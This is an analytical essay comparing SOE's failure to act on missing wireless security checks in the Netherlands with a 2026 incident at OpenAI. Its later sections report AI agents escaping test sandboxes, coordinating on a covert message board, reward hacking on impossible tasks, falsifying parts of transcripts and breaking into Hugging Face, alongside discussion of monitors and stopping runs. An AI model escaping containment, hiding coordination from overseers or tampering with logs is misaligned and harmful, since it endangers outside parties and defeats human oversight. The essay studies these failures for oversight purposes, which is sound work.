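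Baruch Fischhoff's experiments in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) showed how strong this effect can be. He gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He first told some of them how the war had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. These people thought the ending they had heard had been more likely all along, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not heard it. The ending they heard also affected which facts they considered relevant. Many later experiments have found this hindsight bias, though the average effect is modest.

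The shift in relevance is the bigger problem for anyone writing about SOE. A historian who knows that Norman was a prisoner will naturally pick out "hesitant" from a file that may contain similar remarks about dozens of free operators. Marks's memoir, Southgate's angry report and Buckmaster's defence may be selective in the same way, because all three men wrote after they knew the outcome.

Richard Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). He thought the decisive mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive warnings rather than the people who collect them. Leaders have to act on some view of ambiguous evidence, and the obvious remedies create new problems. If analysts always assume the worst, they raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening. On this view, the Germans were bound to deceive SOE some of the time.

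SOE's secrecy rules made its position more like the one Wohlstetter describes. In 1942 SOE knew the Germans had captured a radio from another French circuit, OVERCLOUD, and used it to mislead them, but the rules kept F Section from hearing about it. The rules presumably also kept F Section's staff from learning in late 1943 that others doubted the Dutch radios. So the people who read the French messages lacked two good reasons to take the possibility of capture seriously.

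But the comparison with Pearl Harbor does not hold for the security check. The Americans had not known in advance which decoded message would mean an attack on Hawaii, whereas SOE had chosen its own signal, given it one meaning and assigned it to a particular operator. A missing check was often a false alarm, but London did not need hindsight to know what it was supposed to mean.

Some people also acted on the warnings before they knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have influenced them. The receiving station reported Norman's odd transmission the day it arrived. MI6 told SOE that Lauwers's check was missing, and cut off its own captured operators when their checks went missing. Betts's argument is about whether an organisation can avoid every failure, and it does not excuse the ones SOE could have avoided.

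### Can the files tell bias from reasonable doubt?

A biased officer and a fair-minded one might both dismiss the same missing security check, so the dismissal alone does not show bias. An officer was biased if he demanded proof for every warning but accepted every reassurance without it.

The surviving evidence contains some examples of this. SOE questioned the source of the prisoner's telegram in June 1943 but let Giskes's radio message count against Dourlein and Ubbink. However, the signals staff may have missed Lionel Lee's misplaced checks only through inattention, since a clerk with no opinion about Lee could have made the same mistake.

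MI6 judged the same kind of evidence differently, even though its officers had also recruited their agents and presumably hoped that they were free. If everyone is prone to confirmation bias, it cannot by itself explain why one service broke off contact and the other carried on. Van Der Mandele's diagnosis of "tunnel vision" has the same problem.

The best test would be to mix messages from free and captured operators, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask readers to sort them. If readers did no better than chance, London's doubts were reasonable. If they easily picked out the captured sets, its officers had missed something they could have seen. But the Dutch telegrams and the crucial messages from Norman's and Rousset's sets no longer exist. The surviving records on Norman are mostly staff notes, which show the staff's confidence in his character better than the evidence they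 had against it.

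## What did the people in charge stand to lose by believing the alarm?

MI6 acted on missing security checks in the Netherlands and SOE did not, which may be due to differences between the organisations. Accepting that a missing check was a real warning meant admitting a loss, and SOE was in a worse position than MI6 to admit one. This could have influenced even an honest officer if he found it easier to ask for more proof than to report that his network was gone.

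### SOE and its rivals

MI6 resented SOE from the start. Smith (2022), in *John le Carré's The Looking Glass War*, traces the quarrel as background to a spy novel and quotes Foot's view that MI6 would "quietly have strangled the newcomer in the cradle" if it could. The two services competed for a small pool of agents and equipment, and SOE's sabotage caused disturbance in districts where MI6's informants needed quiet.

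MI6 and SOE also fought over radio. MI6 carried SOE's traffic until June 1942. It thought SOE's plans to put large numbers of secret transmitters into Europe were "extravagant, insecure, fatuous and very dangerous". Richard Gambier-Parry, who ran MI6's communications, wanted either complete control of SOE's radio links or nothing to do with them.

SOE also needed the RAF, because it had no other way to deliver most of its agents and weapons. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, called SOE's work a gamble and his own bombing offensive a certainty, and he did not want to divert aircraft from bombing to SOE.

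When Huub Lauwers first left out his check, on 19 March 1942, SOE was about ten weeks away from taking over its own signals, and the people who reported the omission worked for MI6. Agreeing that the Germans held N Section's radio would have given MI6 an argument that SOE could not be trusted with secret communications. N Section also had an excuse to discount the report, because it came from a service that wanted SOE to fail. These motives are inferred from SOE's position, and no known document shows that Charles Blizard, then head of N Section, thought in these terms.

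Fear of the consequences explains why N Section kept going in 1943 better than it explains why it carried on in 1942. In March 1942 the section had only a handful of agents in the Netherlands, and losing one radio would have been an embarrassment. By May 1943 it believed it had a large sabotage organisation there, which it knew about mainly from radios the Germans controlled. Accepting the warning then would have meant telling the Chiefs of Staff and the RAF that the organisation they had been supplying was a German invention.

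SOE had good reason to fear for its survival. Its supporters fought to keep it after the war, and some argued for disbanding MI6 instead. In January 1946 the Chiefs of Staff put what was left of SOE under MI6. MI6 had critics too, but it could lose a Dutch operator without anyone proposing to abolish it.

### The section that ran the agents also judged them

N Section chose its agents, briefed them, sent them orders and decided whether their messages were genuine. When other people raised doubts, the question was usually referred back to N Section, which had the most to lose if the doubts were right.

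Some officers did act on warnings about agents they ran themselves. Euan Rabagliati, who ran MI6's Dutch agents, cut them off when their checks went missing. Some of SOE's smaller country sections also judged their own agents, and they treated the slightest slip as suspicious. But SOE had nobody whose job was to overrule a section head who was unwilling to police the section.

The signals security group might have done this, but it was out of touch with the country sections and busy with technical work, some of it urgent. *SOE in France* describes how Yolande Beekman, an F Section operator, transmitted from the same place at the same hour on the same three days each week for months, until the Germans located her set. In September 1943, when the Germans had been capturing agents at Dutch landing grounds for more than a year, a member of SOE's security staff argued that radio detection caused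 more casualties than penetration by enemy agents, and expected a new signals plan to solve the problem.

SOE was still reporting on its own failures in December 1945, a month before it closed. In a paper that month, its security staff regretted the lack of a daily traffic review but also defended SOE. They argued that the nature of the work "made penetration inevitable" and that the Germans had not achieved their objects. That view is reasonable for France but hard to hold for the Netherlands.

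Responsibility was just as divided on the Dutch side. *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence* (Braat, 2018) counts nine Dutch secret services in London during the war. Those that gathered intelligence worked with MI6, and those that prepared sabotage worked with SOE. When MI6 heard of arrests, the news therefore had to pass between rival organisations before it reached anyone who could stop a drop.

### The order to Leo Marks

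Leo Marks, SOE's head of agents' codes, wrote in his 1998 memoir that his superiors ordered him to keep his suspicions about the Dutch traffic to himself. If he was right, this is the most direct evidence that SOE's leaders suppressed a warning, but the memoir is the only source for the order. Marks also wrote that Colin Gubbins had questioned him about who else knew. Gubbins died in 1976 and could not reply.

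Other evidence partly supports the story. SOE's own post-mortem confirms that people had doubted the Dutch network, but it dates those doubts to July 1942, six months before Marks's report. The security staff's letter of February 1945 fits his account less well, because it blamed Signals, where Marks worked, as well as the country sections for dismissing the checks. Perhaps his superiors there blocked him, or perhaps the whole directorate, including Marks, did less than he later remembered.

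The order could also have had a legitimate purpose. Marks himself had advised keeping his report from N Section, and Gubbins could reasonably have wanted silence while somebody investigated. But silence would protect the agents only if the flights stopped in the meantime, and we know without relying on Marks's account that they continued until late May 1943.

### German officers defended doubtful agents too

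If SOE's organisation was at fault, a different service with similar incentives should have made similar mistakes. The Abwehr, German military intelligence, made them with its spies in Britain. Under the Double Cross system, MI5, the British security service, caught these spies and controlled what many of them reported to Germany. John Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee, which decided what information the Germans could safely receive.

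Masterman (1972) explains in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, a report he wrote in 1945, why the Abwehr officers who ran these spies kept believing in them. Any member of the Abwehr could recruit and control an agent, and his prestige, and presumably his income, then depended on that agent's reputation. Some officers also wanted to keep a comfortable post in a neutral country. An officer who exposed his own doubtful agent lost all of this. When Berlin or a rival officer doubted an agent, the agent's chief defender was always his own spymaster.

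MI5 unintentionally tested the Germans' trust in their agents when it deliberately ran one so badly that they would realise he was under British control. MI5 wanted to give them a false idea of how a controlled agent behaved, so that its other agents would look genuine. The mistakes were "crass and blatant", but they failed to alert the Germans, who went on treating the man as reliable.

At other times the Germans had better excuses. MI5's agents repeatedly reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came, and MI5 expected these reports to expose the agents. The Germans apparently assumed that the agents had exaggerated, that the British had changed their plans, or that British deception had fooled an honest spy. Each explanation was plausible, as were most of London's explanations for missing checks.

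Headquarters had difficulty correcting the spymasters because they often passed on reports without examining them closely, and sometimes without naming the source. Senior officers therefore could not easily notice that an agent had contradicted himself. The results could be serious, as in 1945, when the German navy closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its own submarines because an agent called TATE had reported minefields, most of which did not exist.

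The Abwehr was also in a long struggle with the SS's security service, which Foot describes, for control of German security work. The SS leader Heinrich Himmler got the Abwehr's chief dismissed in February 1944, and the organisation ceased to exist that June. An officer who announced that Britain controlled his agents would have helped the SS make its case against the Abwehr.

Masterman could observe the Germans' beliefs more directly than their motives. He also thought they failed because spying in an enemy country in wartime is almost hopeless. The Germans had few if any free agents in Britain whose reports might have contradicted the false ones, so even an officer with no personal stake would have found the deception hard to detect.

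Masterman saw the same temptation in MI5, where a keen case officer could become "obsessed with the importance and impeccability of his own cases". But MI5 controlled all its agents centrally and required written approval from a competent authority for every message to Germany. The heads of the section could also sacrifice one case for the good of the others. The officer closest to an agent therefore did not make the final decisions. These rules existed mainly to protect secrets and coordinate lies, so they did not guarantee that MI5 would catch an agent who was deceiving it.

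### Warnings that pile up before a disaster

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into British accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that a disaster usually follows an incubation period. During this period, events that conflict with people's beliefs about the danger build up, but nobody notices them or understands how they fit together. The period ends when something happens that people cannot explain with those beliefs.

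One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a colliery's waste tip slid onto a school and houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board three years earlier about the danger to the school. But people in the coal industry were used to thinking of danger as something underground.

Turner identified several reasons why such warnings fail. People dismiss complaints from outsiders, stop following precautions they consider out of date, and concentrate on a different problem, often a real one, which he called a decoy. If he was right, several offices should each hold part of the truth before a disaster, and outsiders should often see the danger first.

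SOE fits Turner's idea of incubation well. The RAF knew about the aircraft losses, Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne knew that none of the people he had supplied had come back, and MI6 knew about Lauwers's check. F Section thought the checks were a useless precaution, and radio detection may have been the decoy problem that distracted SOE. But Turner started from disasters and worked backwards. Organisations that never have a disaster may also be full of scattered complaints, so finding complaints after a disaster does not show that anyone could have used them to predict it. N Section had also noticed several of its warnings and explained them away, so "incubation" describes only part of what went wrong.

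### What Challenger adds

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and all seven people aboard died.

Engineers had first found hot gas damage to an O-ring after a flight in November 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but they studied it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. When they found more damage on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. At each step, a group accepts a departure from what it originally expected and then comes to see that departure as normal.

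The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The presidential commission later compared all the earlier flights, which nobody had done during the discussion. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

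NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about Thiokol's objection. Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's divisions, ranks and reporting rules can keep people from understanding a danger even when nobody is trying to hide it.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's own rules, and that the pressure to launch had affected their work for so long that continuing to fly seemed reasonable to them. Many people had thought the managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to their schedule. Her findings count against the simplest version of the organisational explanation, and suggest that it may be a mistake to look for an SOE officer who privately knew the truth and protected his career.

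If missing checks became normal at SOE, officers would have reacted less and less as omissions accumulated without visible harm. F Section's experience with Georges Bégué, who often left out his check while he was free, fits that pattern. Lauwers's case fits less well, because N Section explained away his first omission, which came after seventeen correct messages. N Section may have picked up the habit of excusing missing checks from other sections.

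When a damaged booster came back, NASA at least knew that the shuttle had survived that flight. In the Netherlands, however, the Germans were writing the reports of success themselves. N Section could think that ignoring the checks had done no harm because Hermann Giskes, who ran the deception, kept sending it those reports.

Structural secrecy explains De Bruijne's position better than N Section's. The summaries he received left out the checks, so he could not have acted on them. N Section's officers had the information and still carried on. Giving them more information would have done little good unless someone else could have acted on it too.

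### Why people stop raising concerns

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees often share a belief that speaking up about problems is pointless or dangerous. Managers encourage this belief when they dislike criticism, assume they know best, or treat disagreement as disloyalty. It grows stronger as managers keep more decisions to themselves and staff have fewer ways to report problems.

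The article proposed a theory but did not test it. They later interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study with Patricia Hewlin, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That suggests silence is common, but a study this small cannot show how often it causes disasters.

Junior staff at SOE raised concerns. Decoders marked missing security checks, the receiving station reported Gilbert Norman's hesitant transmission, and Marks wrote a report. Silence was therefore not the main problem, though it may explain why people did not repeat their warnings or share them more widely. The security staff's letter about the checks, for example, came ten months after Giskes had ended the Dutch game himself.

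N Section's staff may have learned from an earlier episode that they could lose their posts for voicing suspicion. The section's first head, R. V. Laming, distrusted François van 't Sant, who led the first Dutch intelligence service in London and was the only Dutchman MI6's chief wanted to work with. Laming refused to deal with van 't Sant and tried to persuade others that he was unreliable. Braat thinks this may be why Laming lost his post in the autumn of 1941, a few months before Lauwers's first missing check. The quarrel was personal and had nothing to do with captured radios, so any effect on Laming's successors is a guess.

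### Similar pressures in AI companies

AI companies also have reasons to hope an alarm is false. A company that stops a test or holds back a model can lose time, sales and its lead over competitors, and an employee who keeps raising the concern may worry about losing their job. Two events in late 2026 offer some evidence about these pressures, though the people involved disagree about what happened in the first.

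In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

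The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

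OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. Even if the researchers are right about why they lost their jobs, that would not show that OpenAI ignored a particular alarm.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter's claim that messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". On Morrison and Milliken's theory, this could happen even if OpenAI had acted fairly, because people decide whether to speak based on what they think will happen to them. But the claim comes from the three dismissed employees. Comparing how many concerns staff reported to managers or evaluators before and after October would provide better evidence.

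The second event was a news report about OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

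This is evidence that people inside the companies disagree and that not everyone there is too frightened to talk. It is weaker evidence that managers were overriding warnings, because the sources may not represent the whole staff and both companies said they might slow down. An employee's fear is also a less definite alarm than a missing security check, since employees can share a worry about a model and still disagree about whether that worry justifies stopping a release.

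## Why was OpenAI's evaluation not stopped before the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times in the weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though they weren't supposed to be able to do either. On 27 June on-call staff looked into a security alert and advised that the test could go on. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, and staff restarted the tests two days later.

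Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. It gives the times of events to the minute but contains almost nothing about why the staff decided as they did.

### The test and the message board

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each AI agent (a running copy of a model that can use a computer to carry out a task) has to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet, but they could download software from an internal server that was connected to the outside.

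Agents began misusing the server in the spring, while OpenAI was training new models. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

Some of the later ExploitGym tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for another way to get a passing score. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded it.

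### Who saw the warnings, and what they did

OpenAI's staff received three warnings before the break-in and one after it.

| Warning | Who received it | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: agents use the board and reach the internet | An internal team | OpenAI does not say | Nothing that OpenAI mentions |
| 27 June: alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders | ExploitGym agents were using the server as a message board and a route through the network, but the run need not stop | Let the run continue |
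| 5 July: alert after the server failed | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had gained administrator control of the server | Took it offline, rebuilt it with fixes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July: alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Agents had got into OpenAI's own systems and, it emerged the next day, probably Hugging Face's | Stopped the test and later shut down the main model |

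OpenAI says least about the May sighting. It does not say which team saw the agents' internet access, what kind of access it was, how often the team saw it, whom they told, or why the work carried on. On 26 May, some agents created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. But if the team saw it, they knew that agents were already acting on another company's systems without permission. Their inaction is easier to understand if they saw only a few harmless web requests.

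The alert of 27 June worked as intended. The responders investigated, identified the test responsible and found the message board. OpenAI writes that they "advised" that stopping the run was not required, which leaves open who made the final decision and how much that person knew. OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons or say whether they had heard about the May sighting. They also seem to have missed a more serious problem, which was that agents had gained administrator control of the server the evening before the alert. By OpenAI's account, its staff discovered this only on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server fail.

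This time the responders took the alarm seriously. They removed the shared password that agents had been using, blocked the routes they knew about and told the software's developer about the flaw. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI does not explain why that finding did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

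Rebuilding the server did not change the agents. OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the first message board existed, and a later review found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of its training runs. The timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July, apparently by agents, to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. OpenAI does not say whether anyone looked at these before testing resumed the next day. Early on 8 July an agent reached the internet again, and by that evening agents had a new message board.

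In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, an earlier post about other sandbox escapes, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had warned against relying on this sort of repair. He argued that a developer whose model keeps finding surprising ways out of a sandbox can close the known ones but should expect smarter models to find more.

### The break-in

The agents began misusing other companies' services on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board. Those 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly took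 part.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at the time. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

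OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert that finally led responders to stop the test just after noon (UTC) on 19 July. They began stopping it about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI does not say why responders stopped this run when their colleagues had let the June one continue. One likely reason is that the agents were now deep inside OpenAI's own infrastructure.

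Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI might never have discovered its part in the break-in if its agents had left its own systems alone. That seems too pessimistic, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server.

### Three different failures

Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" when he announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The phrase covers three failures with different causes, and only one resembles what happened in Baker Street.

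OpenAI deliberately ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products: software that blocks dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. It wanted to measure what the models could do without them, which is a reasonable way to measure maximum ability if the sandbox is secure. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI misjudged the risk of leaving the safeguards out, but that decision did not involve dismissing an alarm.

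OpenAI also did not run its best monitors on these evaluations. These were AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and OpenAI used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. The agents' reasoning in the evaluations was often explicit. One agent that came across the board wrote that it was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and declined to join in. No overseer received that sentence in time to use it, which makes this a miss in the terms used for the security checks.

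OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run. Responders received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue.

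The decision of 27 June is the clearest case of people seeing an alarm and discounting it, as SOE's officers did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, writes that OpenAI teams repeatedly saw the message board and decided not to interfere or tell their superiors. This goes a little beyond the evidence for May, since OpenAI does not describe anyone making a decision then. The team may have considered the behaviour and accepted it, or noted it and moved on. It is also unclear whether F Section's officers considered the line about missing checks or only noted it.

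The response to the July outage was a half-measure. Responders believed the alarm but treated it mainly as a server fault. Charles Blizard's brief postponement after Huub Lauwers's first missing check was similar, although OpenAI at least repaired something before carrying on.

### Were the warnings lost in noise?

SOE's officers could say that agents who had not been captured often left out their security checks. OpenAI's responders may also have faced many false alarms. Tens of thousands of agents were running in the July tests alone, and an agent that is trying to hack its target may well set off security alerts without doing anything forbidden. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its staff handled in June or what share were false, so outsiders can't tell whether alarm fatigue played a part.

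The responders who made the decision of 27 June seem to have thought the alarm was true but unimportant, much as nurses in intensive care learn that most genuine alarms for a fast heart rhythm need no treatment. They had investigated the alert and found real, unexpected behaviour. Responders swamped by false alarms tend to dismiss alerts without investigating, so false alarms are a poor explanation for this decision.

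This differs from the Netherlands, where N Section never accepted that the Germans held its radios. Better statistics about false alarms might have helped N Section, but not someone at OpenAI who already knew that agents were using a secret message board and saw no reason to stop them.

The response to the May sighting is better explained by how common odd behaviour is during training. The software developer Willison (2026), commenting on the first public timeline, suspected it was key that the incident began while OpenAI was training a new model. In that kind of training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, and researchers expect many attempts to be strange. A team that sees odd behaviour every day could easily regard one more example as a flaw for the next round of training to fix.

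### An innocent explanation at hand

OpenAI had told the agents to hack, so it was natural to explain suspicious activity as part of the test. Like the excuse that an SOE operator was "just a bit careless", this explanation was often true and accounted for the most visible fact.

A hacking test could explain why an agent was scanning a network, but not why agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other were exchanging notes on a board. The board was much stronger evidence of trouble than the scan, because well-behaved agents would rarely have produced one. It also made the scan more serious, because one agent's discovery could now help hundreds of others.

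Sandbox escapes had also become familiar. Mowshowitz's earlier post mentions one at Anthropic, where testers told the model to try to escape. If staff had seen several escapes that did no damage, they may have come to expect the next one to be harmless too, as Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance would predict. But OpenAI has released nothing that shows how its responders judged earlier escapes, so this is a guess.

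Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Before July, no large group of AI agents was known to have attacked another company without instructions, so a responder in June had no earlier cases showing what a message board usually led to. The wartime case partly answers this objection, because MI6 acted on missing security checks while SOE did not. The AI industry offers no similar contrast. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

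But as with a missing security check, the responders could know that something had gone wrong without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to keep the agents apart and, in many runs, offline, and its staff had seen that neither barrier was working.

### What would it have cost to stop?

As with SOE's drops, whether OpenAI should have paused the evaluation depends on how much worse it would have been to miss a real danger than to stop for a false alarm. If a break-in at another company is 200 times as bad as a two-day pause in testing, OpenAI should have paused if the chance of such a break-in was more than about 0.5%. The ratio is invented, but carrying on would have been the better choice only if a pause was very disruptive or a break-in very unlikely.

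OpenAI stopped these tests for about two days in early July to repair the server, which suggests that a pause was practical. It also had less disruptive options in June. Staff could have cut the agents off from the server, or read some of their reasoning to find out what they were using the board for. OpenAI had a written record of what its agents were doing, whereas SOE could question a suspect operator only over a radio that the Germans might control.

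METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts its investigators examined, making it look as though the agents had run a different command. All the examples the investigators saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The agents mostly left their own reasoning unaltered, and it still revealed what they had done.

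OpenAI ran the tests to find out how dangerous a model was, so that it could choose suitable safeguards before release. Stopping them would have interrupted this safety work, and a responder might have thought that doing so would make OpenAI less safe.

Commercial pressure is harder to assess. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as preparing to sell shares to the public, and the company was working to release its next model, Astra. There is no evidence in OpenAI's account that either plan affected the on-call staff. The dismissals of three safety researchers in October came too late to have influenced the staff.

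The evidence better supports divided responsibility as an explanation. One team knew about the board in May, on-call responders knew in June, and the leaders handling the July outage did not know. Barry Turner's theory of disasters predicts that several offices will each hold part of the truth, but here even one part should have prompted further questions.

The agents also moved much faster than the Germans. Giskes needed weeks to turn one captured radio into several, so London had many chances to reconsider. OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several computer clusters in under 13 hours. By the time a second warning reached the right person, it might have been too late to act on it.

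### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. It also says staff did not yet understand what the message board and internet access meant for containing the agents. Mowshowitz replies that the first two conditions are routine, because developers will always set some impossible tasks by accident and they deliberately train models to persist.

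OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much they fault the company's response. The technical report says that early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the summary published the same day says "should have triggered". OpenAI admits a mistake only in the second wording, though the difference may just reflect careful drafting by lawyers. Mowshowitz found the difference alarming. He calls the failure to act on the sightings, or to report them upwards, "by far the biggest and most alarming" of OpenAI's failures. He also objects that the technical report contains no reasoning from any employee.

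The security consultant Jake Williams criticises the July repair in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). He argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the server and still did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI mentions no new monitoring in its account of the repair. It did restrict what agents could request from the server, but they got around the restrictions within about two days.

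In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Jackson and Ford (2026) are more concerned with who investigated. OpenAI chose the three outside researchers and decided what they could see. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to study more than a thousand long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI, including one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

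The limits of METR's inquiry matter most for the ignored warnings. METR states that the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or the earlier incidents during training. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR's report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains little about what OpenAI's staff were thinking. Leendert Donker had a similar problem in 1949, when the Foreign Office decided which British officers he could question about the Netherlands.

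METR's investigators had a better experience than Donker in other ways. They write that OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited them back twice and supplied more data when they asked. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

OpenAI's remedies address all three failures. It is isolating its sandboxes more strictly, and it now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and testing that involves tool use. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible, and rewriting its rules on who must respond to an alarm and who can halt a run. Mowshowitz thinks many of these steps are good but that they treat particular symptoms. He also fears that if OpenAI relies too heavily on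 its models' written reasoning, the models will learn to hide what they are doing.

### The lawsuits

State attorneys general may be able to learn the staff's reasons. On 4 August a group of them sent OpenAI the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which demands that the company preserve its records, including any "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing. These records could show whether anyone objected to the decision of 27 June.

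California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the attack was a foreseeable result. The warnings of May and June seem to help the state's case, because they show that some employees knew agents were escaping their restrictions. OpenAI could answer that this knowledge was not enough to foresee a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents.

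### A forecast from 2024

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a related question in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He imagined a company that uses AI systems for almost all of its research and catches one of them trying to compromise the servers it runs on. Shlegeris doubted that the discovery would make the company stop, though many people assumed it would. People at the company could dismiss a single episode as one of the strange things that models sometimes do, and stopping would set the company back badly while competitors kept going.

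The events up to 7 July fit his forecast well. OpenAI's staff caught agents getting around their restrictions more than once, but they let one run continue and restarted another after a repair, even though stopping would have meant giving up far less than in his example.

OpenAI did slow down after the break-in. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the main model involved, and it then paused part of its latest models' training. In late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI gave up little by shutting down the main model, a research prototype that only a few employees used. The training pause was a better test of Shlegeris's doubts, because OpenAI says it caused significant cost and delay. But the pause was temporary, and OpenAI had released Astra models by December.

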